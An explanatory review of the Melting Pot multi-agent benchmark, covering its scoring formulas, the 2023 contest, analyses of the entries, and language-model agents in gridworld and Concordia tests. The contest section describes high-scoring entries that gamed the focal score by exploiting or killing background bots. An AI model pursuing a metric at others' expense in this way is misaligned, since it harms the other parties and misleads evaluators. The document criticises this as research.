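# Melting Pot and what simple multi-agent testbeds show about cooperation between AI agents

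## What Melting Pot tests and how it scores agents

Melting Pot is a suite of small two-dimensional computer games for testing how artificial agents behave in groups. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues revised and enlarged it in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022). Each agent is a program that controls one character in a game. The agents under test train together for as long as their designers like. They then play the same game in a group that includes characters they did not encounter in training, and Melting Pot measures how much reward they collect there.

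The agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when something good happens, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs learn in one world, so each one's best choice depends on what the others have learned to do.

The games are gridworlds, simple simulated worlds in which agents move around a grid, collect things and affect one another. In most of them, a character sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, with nine rows ahead of it and one behind. It can step and turn, and in many games it can also fire a beam that "zaps" another player out of the game for a while. Agents have to discover the rules by playing. Some games are pure contests and some give all players the same goal, but most are mixed-motive, meaning the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

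### Two social dilemmas

Many of the mixed-motive games are social dilemmas, in which each individual gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines this precisely for games that unfold over many moves. C(k) and D(k) are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when k of the N players cooperate. The game is a social dilemma if it meets three conditions. First, players do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, so C(N) > D(0). Second, cooperators do better when everyone cooperates than when they are among defectors. Third, defectors do better than cooperators, so D(k) > C(k), when few players cooperate, when many do, or in both cases. Hughes and colleagues call the temptation to defect "fear" when few others cooperate, since a lone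 cooperator gets exploited, and "greed" when many do.

The same researchers built Clean Up, a public goods dilemma in which players must give up some of their own reward to provide something everybody shares. In Melting Pot's version, seven players earn 1 point for each apple they pick in an orchard. A nearby river fills with pollution at a steady rate. Apples grow more slowly as the pollution rises, and past a certain level they stop growing. Players can clean the river only from close by, so they must leave the orchard while others eat. Each player does best by staying among the apples as long as somebody else cleans, but if everybody stays there, the apples run out.

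Commons Harvest tests restraint instead of effort. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, adapted it from experiments in which people played a similar game on a screen. Apples grow in patches, and a picked apple grows back only if others remain nearby. In Melting Pot, the chance of regrowth per time step is 0.025 with three or more apples within two squares, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one, and zero with none. A player has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the game is nearly over, unless another player might eat it first.

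Learning can make this worse. When Perolat and colleagues trained a group of self-interested agents, the agents at first wandered at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 rounds, they harvested well enough to strip the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had by acting at random.

### Why strangers make the test

Before Melting Pot, researchers had no common test for how well such agents would do with anyone other than their training partners. Teams working on the competitive games StarCraft II and Capture the Flag had tested agents with unfamiliar opponents, but in mixed-motive games researchers usually relied on the reward that a group earned among themselves. That reward can be misleading. Suppose that seven agents learn Clean Up together, and that two of them always clean while five always eat. The group earns well, but if two strangers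 who only eat replace the cleaners, nobody cleans and the orchard dies. Agapiou and colleagues warn that researchers who don't test agents with strangers may mistake agents' increasingly adapting too closely to one another for progress.

Other branches of machine learning guard against the problem by holding back test data, such as pictures that an image classifier never saw in training. This takes a lot of work for games, since every new test environment is almost a new computer game. Leibo and colleagues instead create new tests by changing the other players, which are part of the environment from any one player's point of view. Reinforcement learning can produce the new players with fairly little human work.

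A **substrate** is the rules, map and objects of a game, without any agents. The **focal population** is the group of agents under test. The **background population** is a group of co-players, which Leibo and colleagues call bots, that the testers supply and the focal agents never met in training. A **scenario** combines a substrate with a background population and a fixed number of places for each population. Designers may train their agents on the substrate without limit and by any method, but not on the scenarios, and the agents do not learn during a test.

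Melting Pot tests social generalization, which means performing well with unfamiliar co-players in a familiar substrate. In *Melting Pot*, the public announcement of the suite, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) contrast this with physical variation, and give the example of a self-driving car that has to cope with changes in weather or lighting as well as with other drivers. Melting Pot keeps the physical conditions constant. Designers train a separate set of agents for each substrate, so a high average score across the suite is evidence of a good training method, but it is little evidence of whether any one agent could transfer its social behavior from one game to another.

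The newer benchmark *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) drops the familiar substrate by generating a new map and some new hidden rules for each episode of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In its version of Clean Up, players must work out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, and there are 57,657,600 possible sets of tool rules. An agent therefore has to learn about the river and its companions at the same time. Melting Pot deliberately separates these two problems, which makes failures easier to interpret but the test narrower.

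### Resident, visitor and universalization modes

Leibo and colleagues explain their choice of scenarios with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so its driving policy has to work in both cases. Melting Pot therefore varies the proportion of tested agents across its scenarios.

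In **resident mode**, the focal agents are the majority, and the test is whether their way of cooperating survives when a few outsiders join. One Clean Up scenario puts four focal agents with three others who eat apples and never clean the river. If the four respond by no longer cleaning it either, everyone's reward collapses.

In **visitor mode**, the focal agents are the minority, and the scenarios usually test whether they can recognise local customs and fit in. In Allelopathic Harvest, a game about planting berries, everyone's berries ripen faster when one colour dominates the map. Four focal agents that prefer red join twelve bots that persistently plant green. Planting red slows the harvest for all sixteen, so the visitors do best to plant green. In a Clean Up visitor scenario, four bots do nearly all the cleaning and hardly eat, so the three focal agents waste their time if they help.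 Some scenarios in the 2021 suite fall between the two modes, with equal numbers of focal agents and bots.

**Universalization mode** uses no bots. The testers fill every player slot with copies of one policy from the focal population to see what happens when everyone behaves the same way. In Clean Up, this exposes free riders, because nobody cleans the river, and also agents that clean so much they never eat. Leibo and colleagues concede that the mode does not really test generalization, since a designer could easily run the same exercise in training, but they kept it because it helps diagnose failures. The protocol in *Melting Pot 2.0* defines only resident and visitor mode, and Google DeepMind's project page no longer lists universalization among the suite's aims.

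There is still pressure against specialists, because testers fill each focal seat by a separate random draw from the trained agents. In the 2.0 baselines, the same agent could fill several seats at once. If a population has one agent that specializes in cleaning, a game may include three copies of it or none. Agents can still divide the work, but they have to do it during the game by watching each other.

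### Making the bots

The 2021 paper sets out three steps, and *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) repeats them for a public competition held in 2023.

A designer first chooses a behaviour for the bots. The game software registers events, such as one player zapping another or eating an apple, and the designer can attach extra rewards or penalties to them. To get "pacifist" bots for Commons Harvest, Agapiou and colleagues penalized every use of the zapping beam during training. Bots trained this way have a much easier task than the focal agents, which learn only from the picture on their screen and the game's own reward.

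Some behaviours depend too much on circumstances to be trained with a single reward, so the designers use what they call a puppet. They train one neural network to pursue several simple goals, switching the goal at random and rewarding the network for following the current one. During play, a short hand-written program chooses the goal using if-then rules. The designers used this method for the Clean Up bots that clean only when enough others are cleaning.

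The bots will also meet unfamiliar agents, so the designers train them alongside some agents that resemble likely focal agents. Finally, each candidate bot plays 10 to 30 episodes with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and the designers discard candidates that do not behave as intended. Mistakes still get through. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, a copy of the project's release notes, one of the contest's Clean Up scenarios ran with the wrong bot, and one scenario in another game was an exact duplicate of the one next to it.

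In Commons Harvest: Partnership, each walled orchard has two entrances, so a pair of players must each guard one and rely on the other not to overeat. Leibo and colleagues knew that current agents had great trouble learning this, so to create reliable partners they penalized bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. The bots came to treat the line as a wall, guarded their own entrance and harvested their own half with care. This makes them reliable partners for the purpose of the test, although they have learned nothing about trust. Designers can therefore supply partners whose behavior agents have trouble learning, but focal agents still only meet the kinds of stranger that a designer thought of and managed to produce.

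### The score

Melting Pot's main measure is the **focal per-capita return**, the average reward of the focal agents in a scenario, leaving out the bots. For a game with N players it is

R̄ = (1/m) · Σᵢ cᵢ · E(Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the total reward of player i over an episode, cᵢ is 1 if that player is focal and 0 if it is a bot, and m is the number of focal players. E is the average over the random draws that fill the seats and chance events in the game.

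Raw returns are not comparable between games, so the testers rescale them:

score = (return − worst reference) / (best reference − worst reference)

The worst reference score usually comes from an agent that acts at random. The best usually comes from an "exploiter", a selfish agent that the testers train directly on the scenario, including its bots, which contestants are not allowed to do. A score of 0.8 means that the focal agents' result was 80 per cent of the way from the worst reference to the best, not necessarily 80 per cent of the highest result possible.

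In social dilemmas the difference can be large, because selfish exploiters fail at them too. Agapiou and colleagues report that in the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, which makes other agents' scaled scores look too good. In Coins, a two-player game in which each player loses points when the other takes their coins, the random agent does so badly that every other agent appears competent, although none of the baseline agents had learned to cooperate. The contest organizers scaled scores by the range of the 2.0 baselines. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that an entry could therefore score above 1 by beating the best baseline or below 0 by doing worse than the worst.

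A larger issue is that the average leaves out the bots' returns. For example, a Clean Up scenario might have five focal agents, two bots, and reference returns of 10 and 50 (all numbers in this example are invented). Under policy A, the focal agents share the orchard with the bots, while under policy B they zap any bot that comes near an apple.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return per focal agent | 40 | 44 |
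| Return per bot | 35 | 0 |
| Score | (40 − 10) / 40 = 0.75 | (44 − 10) / 40 = 0.85 |
| Total reward of all seven players | 270 | 220 |

Policy B wins by a clear margin, and the group as a whole is 50 points poorer for it.

Leibo and colleagues saw the gap and proposed secondary measures to go with the main score. One is the **background per-capita return**, the same average taken over the bots; here it is 35 under policy A and 0 under policy B. They suggest that it may hint at how trained agents would affect people. The other is equality among the bots, which they take from Perolat and colleagues:

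Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|) / (2n · Σᵢ rᵢ)

where n is the number of bots and rᵢ is the return of bot i, with negative returns counted as zero. Two bots with 35 points each give Q = 1. If one had 70 and the other nothing, Q would be 0.5. Under policy B the formula divides zero by zero and has no value, so equality is of no use without the background return beside it. There is a practical catch as well: Leibo and colleagues reported these measures only for scenarios in which the bots were at least half of the players, because a resident scenario has too few bots for a decent sample. A five-against-two game like the one above would have dropped out.

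Agapiou and colleagues don't rank agents by total reward because the total is always zero in a purely competitive game, so it can't be used across the whole suite. That is a fair reason for the suite but a weak one for Clean Up, where the total is meaningful. Perolat and colleagues had already argued that no single number can adequately describe a group with mixed incentives. In their experiment, income rose while peace declined, because the apple harvest eventually recovered when agents began zapping one another, leaving fewer of them to harvest at any moment.

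The main score also does not measure how the focal agents divide their reward among themselves. Agapiou and colleagues note that agents who learned to take turns in an orchard would score the same as agents who let a few owners keep everything, if their average reward were the same.

### What version 2.0 changed, and what is missing

The 2021 suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for two to sixteen players. Version 2.0 has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. Its main addition to the protocol is player roles. In the first version, all players in a game had the same kinds of observations and the same actions. In 2.0, these can depend on a player's role, which allows asymmetric games. Designers know which roles exist and train agents for each, but they do not know what mix of roles a scenario will use.

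Version 2.0 also replaced every substrate, bot and scenario from version 1, according to the release notes. Some names carried over, but a 2021 score and a 2.0 score come from different tests even when the name is the same. Commons Harvest: Open had sixteen players in 2021, and its 2.0 scenarios have seven. The "suspicious" bots in Clean Up used to join in once two others were cleaning, and now join only once three are.

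Leibo and colleagues listed what they had left out: turn-based games, games with realistic physics and, the largest category, communication and language. They thought others could add language later. Its absence matters a good deal in a test of cooperation, because people cooperate partly through persuasion, negotiation, commitments and promises, all of which Agapiou and colleagues list. Players in Clean Up can watch and zap one another, and go to the river or stay away from it, but they cannot agree on a cleaning rota or promise to take the next shift. Members of the same group later built a text-based successor, Concordia, in which agents can talk.

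## Whether a high score shows cooperation

Melting Pot's main score leaves out the bots' reward, so it can measure cooperation only if agents must cooperate to earn a high reward themselves. The organisers of the 2023 contest thought this was the case. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, describes settings in which agents must cooperate to get a high per-capita return, for instance by "sanctioning defectors". AIcrowd's *Welcome to MeltingPot Challenge 2023* told entrants that success required "true cooperative intelligence". The results support this belief in some games and contradict it in others.

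### The 2021 baselines

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on the first version of the suite. A3C was a standard method, V-MPO was a newer one that did very well in single-player tasks, and OPRE was designed for games with several players. For each of the 21 substrates, they trained as many agents as the game had players, for a billion steps each. They also trained a "prosocial" variant of each algorithm, in which the agents shared their rewards during training, so each learned to raise the group's average reward instead of its own. They didn't train prosocial variants on the purely competitive games, where that average is always zero.

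If agents needed to cooperate to score well, the prosocial agents should have had an advantage. Overall, they scored lower than the selfish ones.

Stag Hunt shows one reason why a high score may not mean more cooperation. Players collect items that stand for hunting stag or hare, then meet in pairs. Two stag hunters do best, but a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter does badly, so cooperating is a risk. Prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well in training as selfish ones, but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had trained only with one another and shared all rewards, so they had learned only to cooperate. When they met bots that defected, they kept cooperating and got low rewards. The same happened in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players must make the same choice but prefer different ones.

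In Clean Up, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. With shared rewards, a cleaner receives a seventh of a point for every apple that anyone eats, so it has a reason to clean even when far from the orchard. Leibo and colleagues concluded that an agent would need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to circumstances to do well across the suite.

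Sharing rewards also makes learning harder. A shared reward doesn't clearly indicate whose action earned it, and an agent can collect its share while doing nothing, a problem researchers call the "lazy agent" problem.

The bots usually earned more beside prosocial agents than beside selfish ones, as expected, since the prosocial agents had trained to raise other players' rewards. The main exceptions were Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking, where the prosocial agents had never properly learned the task and so made poor partners. In Chicken, where the worst outcome comes when both players defect, prosocial agents greatly raised the bots' income but made it slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suspected that some bots had found a prosocial player to exploit and others had not. A high return for the bots can therefore mean that they are exploiting the focal agents.

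On average, the bots did better alongside lower-scoring agents. This pattern was visible two years before the contest, although Leibo and colleagues calculated the bots' returns for only some of the scenarios.

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the experiment for version 2.0, and some of the results changed. A3C, which they renamed ACB, rose from last to first among the three algorithms, probably because they had added a component that keeps rewards of very different sizes on a common scale. Prosocial agents still scored lower overall and were still the only ones to learn Clean Up, but they now did best in Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two of the Commons Harvest games. The scenarios and the training set-up had both changed, so it is hard to say why the Stag Hunt result differed. The 2021 result is evidence that prosocial training can leave agents open to exploitation, but it does not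 always have that effect.

In one Collaborative Cooking scenario in Melting Pot 2.0, an agent that acted at random outscored every trained agent. The bots it was paired with were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way.

### The contest and its definition of cooperation

The Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran the contest in the autumn of 2023, with $10,000 in prizes. Its four substrates included Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest. In the third, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, eight players collect items that stand for cooperating or defecting and then meet in pairs. In the fourth, Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward by claiming walls with a beam. They can also break through walls and zap one another, and a player who is killed does not come back.

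Teams first developed their agents against 22 public scenarios, with full access to the bots' code. They then had ten days to submit agents to 12 held-out scenarios, see their scores and make changes. For the final, the organisers used all 51 held-out scenarios, including those 12, and ran most entries for 80 episodes in each. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best baseline from version 2.0.

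Trivedi and colleagues wanted the contest to measure "cooperative intelligence", which they define informally as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. Their formal definition is

CI(F) = ∫ R̄(F(M) | S) dP(S)

F is a training method, M is a substrate, and F(M) is the population of agents that the method produces there. S is a scenario, P is the weight given to each scenario, and R̄ is the focal per-capita return. The cooperative intelligence of a method is therefore the weighted average reward of its agents over a chosen set of scenarios.

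Trivedi and colleagues measure social welfare by the total reward of all players, including bots. That total is part of the informal definition but not the formula. To connect the two, they used only scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. This condition is too weak to ensure that the score tracks cooperation, because it doesn't rule out scenarios in which agents can also do well without promoting social welfare.

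Because the formula averages results, a team can make up for a terrible result in one game with an excellent one in another. The weights reflect what the organisers found interesting, so a different mix of scenarios would change the score. Trivedi and colleagues measure welfare by adding up rewards because it is simple, but they mention alternatives such as Rawlsian welfare, which is based on the worst-off player.

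### How the best entries played

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote rules for its agents instead of training them. It wrote a separate set for each game and adjusted the rules after watching how the agents did.

In Territory: Rooms, each of their agents begins by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour does not do the same, the agent treats it as a bot. The agents claim any walls they can reach, including walls that bots have already claimed, and from step 70 they break into other rooms. When they can reach a bot, they try to get it within zapping range, and they track when it last fired so that they can attack before it can fire again.

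Their Clean Up agents start by lining up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others at the wall only eat. This is a neat way to divide roles that the agents cannot agree on in advance, and the bots benefit from the clean river too. But the cleaners leave to eat once they have seen two or three other players in the water. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents collect red items, which stand for defection, whenever they can see any.

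Some teams that used machine learning also wanted to treat bots differently. MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the bots. But agents found it too hard to tell the two apart from the picture on their screens, so the team trained them to cooperate with everybody, which generally earned more than constant defection. Another team, rookie, described much the same ideal. At least some of the cooperation between learned agents and strangers therefore happened because the agents could not recognise strangers, and a more perceptive agent trained for the same score might well have cooperated less.

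Trivedi and colleagues compared focal and background returns for the top 12 teams and found that teams with high scores often left the background bots with low returns. The problem was worst among entries with hand-written rules. In one game the researchers watched on video, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory.

That game is a serious problem for the premise, because the two agents cooperate with each other and score higher for it. It is also a problem for the contest's measure of social welfare, because the survivors can claim the walls that the bot would have held, and the total reward of all the players might hardly fall. Only a measure of the bot's own reward would be sure to show what happened to it.

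A case from Clean Up is less clear. Some of the bots start cleaning when they see a focal agent clean. The focal agents formed a line to recognise one another, got the bots to start cleaning, and then switched to eating apples full time. Trivedi and colleagues do not regard this as necessarily antisocial. Everyone does get apples, but the bots do the cleaning.

The organisers drew three lessons:

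- Hand-written policies were more narrowly fitted to the focal score than learned ones. The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not thought about people writing the rules by hand.
- They should have ranked teams on each substrate separately. The top two teams excelled in a few games and did very badly in others. The final scenarios may also have been too similar to the public ones.
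- They should have used several measures of social welfare, which would have done more to discourage antisocial play.

### Inferring abilities from the scores

Tešić and colleagues reanalysed the contest data in 2025 to find out which abilities the entries had. The organisers had marked whether each of the 51 scenarios made each of 16 demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. An entry that scores lower whenever a scenario calls for reciprocity probably lacks that ability.

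Their model gives each entry a "base chance", ρ, and an ability, θⱼ, for each demand j. For every scenario it takes one factor per demand:

λⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario makes demand j, and ρ if it does not

Expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

The model multiplies the factors, so strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another. The scores run from 0 to 1. Tešić and colleagues fitted the model to each entry separately, using average scores over blocks of five episodes. The table gives some of their estimates for the winning entry and for another team's entry that also beat the baselines.

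| Estimate | Winning entry | Entry from team 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Visiting a group of strangers | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Following conventions | 0.57 | 0.67 |

When a scenario requires reciprocity, the model replaces one factor of 0.84 with 0.42, which halves the winner's expected score. The other entry's expected score falls by only about a fifth. But the winner was expected to do slightly better than usual when visiting strangers.

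Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries had a higher base chance, meaning they did better in scenarios that made none of these demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. Several entries based on learning also had a high base chance, so the pattern was not confined to entries with hand-written rules. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability.

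The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Some tags apply to only a handful of scenarios, so the estimates for those abilities are imprecise. Other tags always appear together. "Time pressure", "partner choice" and "ostracism" mark exactly the same scenarios, as do "teaching" and "sanctioning", so the data cannot separate an ability to teach from an ability to punish.

After removing duplicates, Tešić and colleagues had 13 tags. They kept only the seven associated with lower scores, because a demand should make a scenario harder. As a result, the entries taken together were bound to look worse when those demands were present. The six tags they dropped may include forms of cooperation that the top teams were good at.

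Because the tags are sparse, most of the factors in most scenarios are the base chance, ρ, so nearly any entry with a high average score will receive a high ρ. The link between base chance and rank therefore partly restates the ranking, and Tešić and colleagues allow that it may reflect general competence. Small differences in ρ also produce larger differences in expected score. With no demands present, the expected score is ρ⁷, or about 0.29 for the winner and 0.22 for the entry from team 5.

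The differences in reciprocity are more informative, but the model doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to. Marlshmallows' agents collected defection items in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their low reciprocity estimate may come largely from that one game. The published rules and the bots' returns are better evidence of how the winners played than the inferred abilities are.

### Whether the fault lies in the metric

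A defender of Melting Pot can reply that none of this discredits the suite. The contest organisers chose a single measure and a particular set of scenarios, and teams optimised for them. The same episodes also provide the bots' returns, which Leibo and colleagues proposed as a secondary measure in 2021, and the organisers discovered the problem by looking at them. Researchers can also add other measures. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), for example, examines the fairness of the group's outcome in Clean Up alongside the agents' performance.

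I think this reply is mostly right, but accepting it means giving up the original premise that a high focal return alone proves cooperation.

Researchers also have to interpret secondary measures such as the bots' returns scenario by scenario, knowing what each bot does. Punishing a free rider lowers its income, but the Cooperative AI Foundation listed sanctioning defectors among the cooperative behaviours it hoped to see. Some of the public Territory scenarios include a bot that attacks its neighbours, and others include one that does nothing. A low return means something different for each of these bots, and for a peaceful bot that two strangers kill.

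A measure that organisers check after the contest can reveal antisocial play, but it gives teams no reason to avoid such play. If the bots' returns counted towards the ranking, teams would have a reason to look after the bots, and perhaps also to let the bots exploit their agents, as seems to have happened to the prosocial agents in Chicken.

### Results since the contest

In a report presented in December 2024, Trivedi and colleagues called Melting Pot an unsolved problem, with room for improvement in the vast majority of scenarios. They based that judgement on agents from 2023, so it is now three years out of date.

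Researchers have made progress on individual games. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained agents to favour actions that help another player if their dealings so far have gone well, and to avoid those actions if they have gone badly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produces behaviour close to tit-for-tat. In the two test scenarios of Commons Harvest: Open, five copies of their best agent played with two selfish bots and averaged 1.63 on the normalised scale, while no other method averaged more than 0.94. The agents kept more apple patches alive for longer. Bots can eat from those patches too, so a high score is better evidence of cooperation here than in Territory. However, Duque and colleagues picked the best of ten training runs, and Commons Harvest was not one of the contest's games.

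Other researchers run their own tests on Melting Pot's games. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes training on five of the games and testing on a sixth. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a two-player version of a cooperative mining game. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports a score of 100 per cent for its method on Clean Up, but the scale seems to run from the worst to the best of the methods compared, so the score does not mean the method has solved the game. None of these results shows how a current agent would do on the contest's 51 scenarios.

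## The same kind of test with language-model agents

The agents in the 2021 baselines and the 2023 contest either learned each game by playing it or followed rules that people had written for it. A language-model agent chooses its actions using a large language model, which has already learned from a great deal of text about cooperation and may never have played the game before the test. It also hasn't trained with partners it could adapt to too closely. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the cooking game Overcooked, reinforcement-learning agents performed much worse with unfamiliar partners, while the performance of language-model agents did not drop.

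Researchers have tested language-model agents in two ways. Some put them into Melting Pot's substrates, which requires describing the grid in text. Others keep the protocol of testing agents with unfamiliar agents in held-out scenarios, but replace the gridworlds with situations described in text.

### From grid to words

Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, used Commons Harvest. They first gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the map as a matrix of symbols, but the models had trouble locating objects. So they wrote a program that describes each nearby object in a sentence, with its coordinates and, for an apple, the tree it belongs to. The agent also receives a list of what has changed since its last turn. It replies with a high-level action, such as going to a position, exploring, or zapping a named player, and ordinary code works out the individual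 steps.

This translation layer makes the agent's task easier. Mosquera and colleagues told their agents which apples form a patch and that an empty patch never recovers, while a reinforcement-learning agent has to discover both from the picture.

The results are mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. Three agents shared six trees, and each setting ran ten times. Agents with no assigned personality earned the most, followed by agents told to be selfish and then agents told to be cooperative. The cooperative agents rarely zapped anyone, although zapping was the only way to stop another player from overeating. Mosquera and colleagues concluded that the models equated cooperation with not attacking. All the groups moved towards the last apple on a tree about equally often, so the instructions made little difference to restraint.

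Only one of their settings included Melting Pot's bots, which ate without restraint and attacked other players. The bots earned more than the language-model agents. The language-model agents could act on information about a partner when they were given it. In another setting, the researchers told all the agents that one of them, called Pedro, was selfish, and the two others aimed 86 per cent of their successful attacks at Pedro.

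Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that works out such information for itself. It writes down several guesses about another player's strategy, such as "always defects", and uses each guess to predict what that player will do next. Each guess has a value V, which changes after every prediction:

V ← V + 0.3 · (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once a guess's score reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that guess. A score that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to get there, and one wrong prediction then lowers it to about 0.23, so the agent can quickly abandon a guess when a partner changes its behaviour. As in the earlier study, the agent gets an explanation of the rules in its prompt, and a pathfinding program handles movement.

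Cross and colleagues ran this agent, with GPT-4 as its model, in 30 test scenarios from four substrates. It earned more than the reinforcement-learning baselines in three of the four, even though the baselines had trained for at least a billion steps. Two of those three substrates are versions of rock, paper, scissors and the third is a cooking game with a shared goal, so none is a social dilemma. In the fourth, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the language-model agent had the best result in five of ten scenarios, but OPRE, one of the 2021 baseline algorithms, earned more overall.

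The agent did show some skill with partners there. When it met bots that defected at first but would cooperate after being punished, it defected until they began cooperating, then cooperated too. It performed poorly on simpler things, often crossing the map for an item when a similar one was nearby.

### Poor cooperation or poor navigation

A low score in a gridworld may therefore be weak evidence about cooperation. Mao and Perrault (2026) give an extreme example from Clean Up in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*. They asked seven copies of a 4-billion-parameter model to choose raw moves. When the prompt told one agent that it was facing west and that the dirt was to the north, the agent fired its cleaning beam west, into the sand. Across 5,250 decisions, the agents fired the beam 95.8 per cent of the time, did nothing the rest of the time, and never turned or took a step.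 They earned nothing. Someone who saw only the list of actions might have concluded that the agents were highly cooperative.

Mao and Perrault then gave the same model a menu of feasible actions, such as "eat apple" or "clean dirt", and let a planning program carry them out. In Commons Harvest, the untrained model went from zero to an average of 76.6 apples, so navigation had been the obstacle to earning anything. But once the agents could reach the apples, they also had a cooperation problem, and they stripped all six patches by about the halfway point. In Clean Up, the menu alone left the score at zero, and the agents needed further training before some cleaned while others ate. That training rewarded each agent for the whole team's apples, which removes much of the dilemma, and the agents never played with unfamiliar agents.

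Stronger models may still struggle with grids. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), three recent models that take images as input, including Claude Opus 4.8, solved 6 of 150 maze episodes. Another way to avoid the problem is to have a model write a program that plays the game. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) does this for Clean Up, but one program controls every player, so no player has an unfamiliar partner.

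No published study appears to have run a frontier model from 2025 or 2026 on Melting Pot's original test scenarios. Guo and colleagues came closest, testing eight recent models in their extended versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Their text interface lists each available move and its immediate effect, including which piece of waste a shot would hit, so agents are much less likely to fail by getting lost. Five agents play five rounds on the same map, keep notes between rounds, and cannot talk to each other.

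When all five agents ran on the same model, fewer agents did the cleaning as the rounds went on in nearly every team. This seems to have been a sensible division of labour for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4, since their total cleaning and rewards stayed high. GPT-6 Sol and several other models cleaned less in later rounds and earned less. In the harvest game, every team ate its last apple before the round ended. Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive longest, but from the third round its agents mostly wrote that restraint was pointless because the other agents, all copies of the same model, would strip the trees.

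Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one game. In Clean Up, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that another agent never cleaned and kept cleaning anyway. The group did well, but Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies. In the harvest game, it stopped holding back and wrote that "Apples held back mostly go to others". That remark shows that it understood the dilemma, and eating quickly may well have been its best choice while the other four stripped the trees. This is better evidence about cooperation than any raw gridworld score, although it comes from only three maps per game and, unlike Melting Pot's bots, the co-players were not chosen to test a particular social skill.

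### Concordia and its 2024 contest

Concordia avoids the grid altogether. Agents say in ordinary language what they are trying to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens, tells the agents what they observe, and works out the scores. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a contest held with it in 2024, which had five substrates:

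| Substrate | Situation |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends want to meet at the same pub but have different favourites, and a pub may be closed |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over prices for several rounds |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers can strike or keep earning; wages rise only if enough of them strike |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and their elders must satisfy influential villagers |
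| Reality Show | Contestants talk and then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt |

The organisers kept Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes. The background players behaved in familiar human ways, such as being stubborn or cooperating only if others did. Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 held-out ones that changed the time, place and number of players. The leading entries also played each other.

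According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final entry. Every entry ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and control what the model was asked. The organisers required the same small model for every entry to keep costs down and stop richer teams from buying an advantage.

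Unlike Melting Pot's focal per-capita return, an agent's score in Smith and colleagues' protocol depends on the proportion of all players, including background players, who end up cooperating together. Designers decide beforehand which strategies in each substrate count as cooperative. An agent should therefore gain nothing by driving a stranger out of the game, which the Territory agents did in 2023. One drawback is that the score depends on the designers' opinion of what counts as cooperation. Another is that it depends partly on what the agent's partners do.

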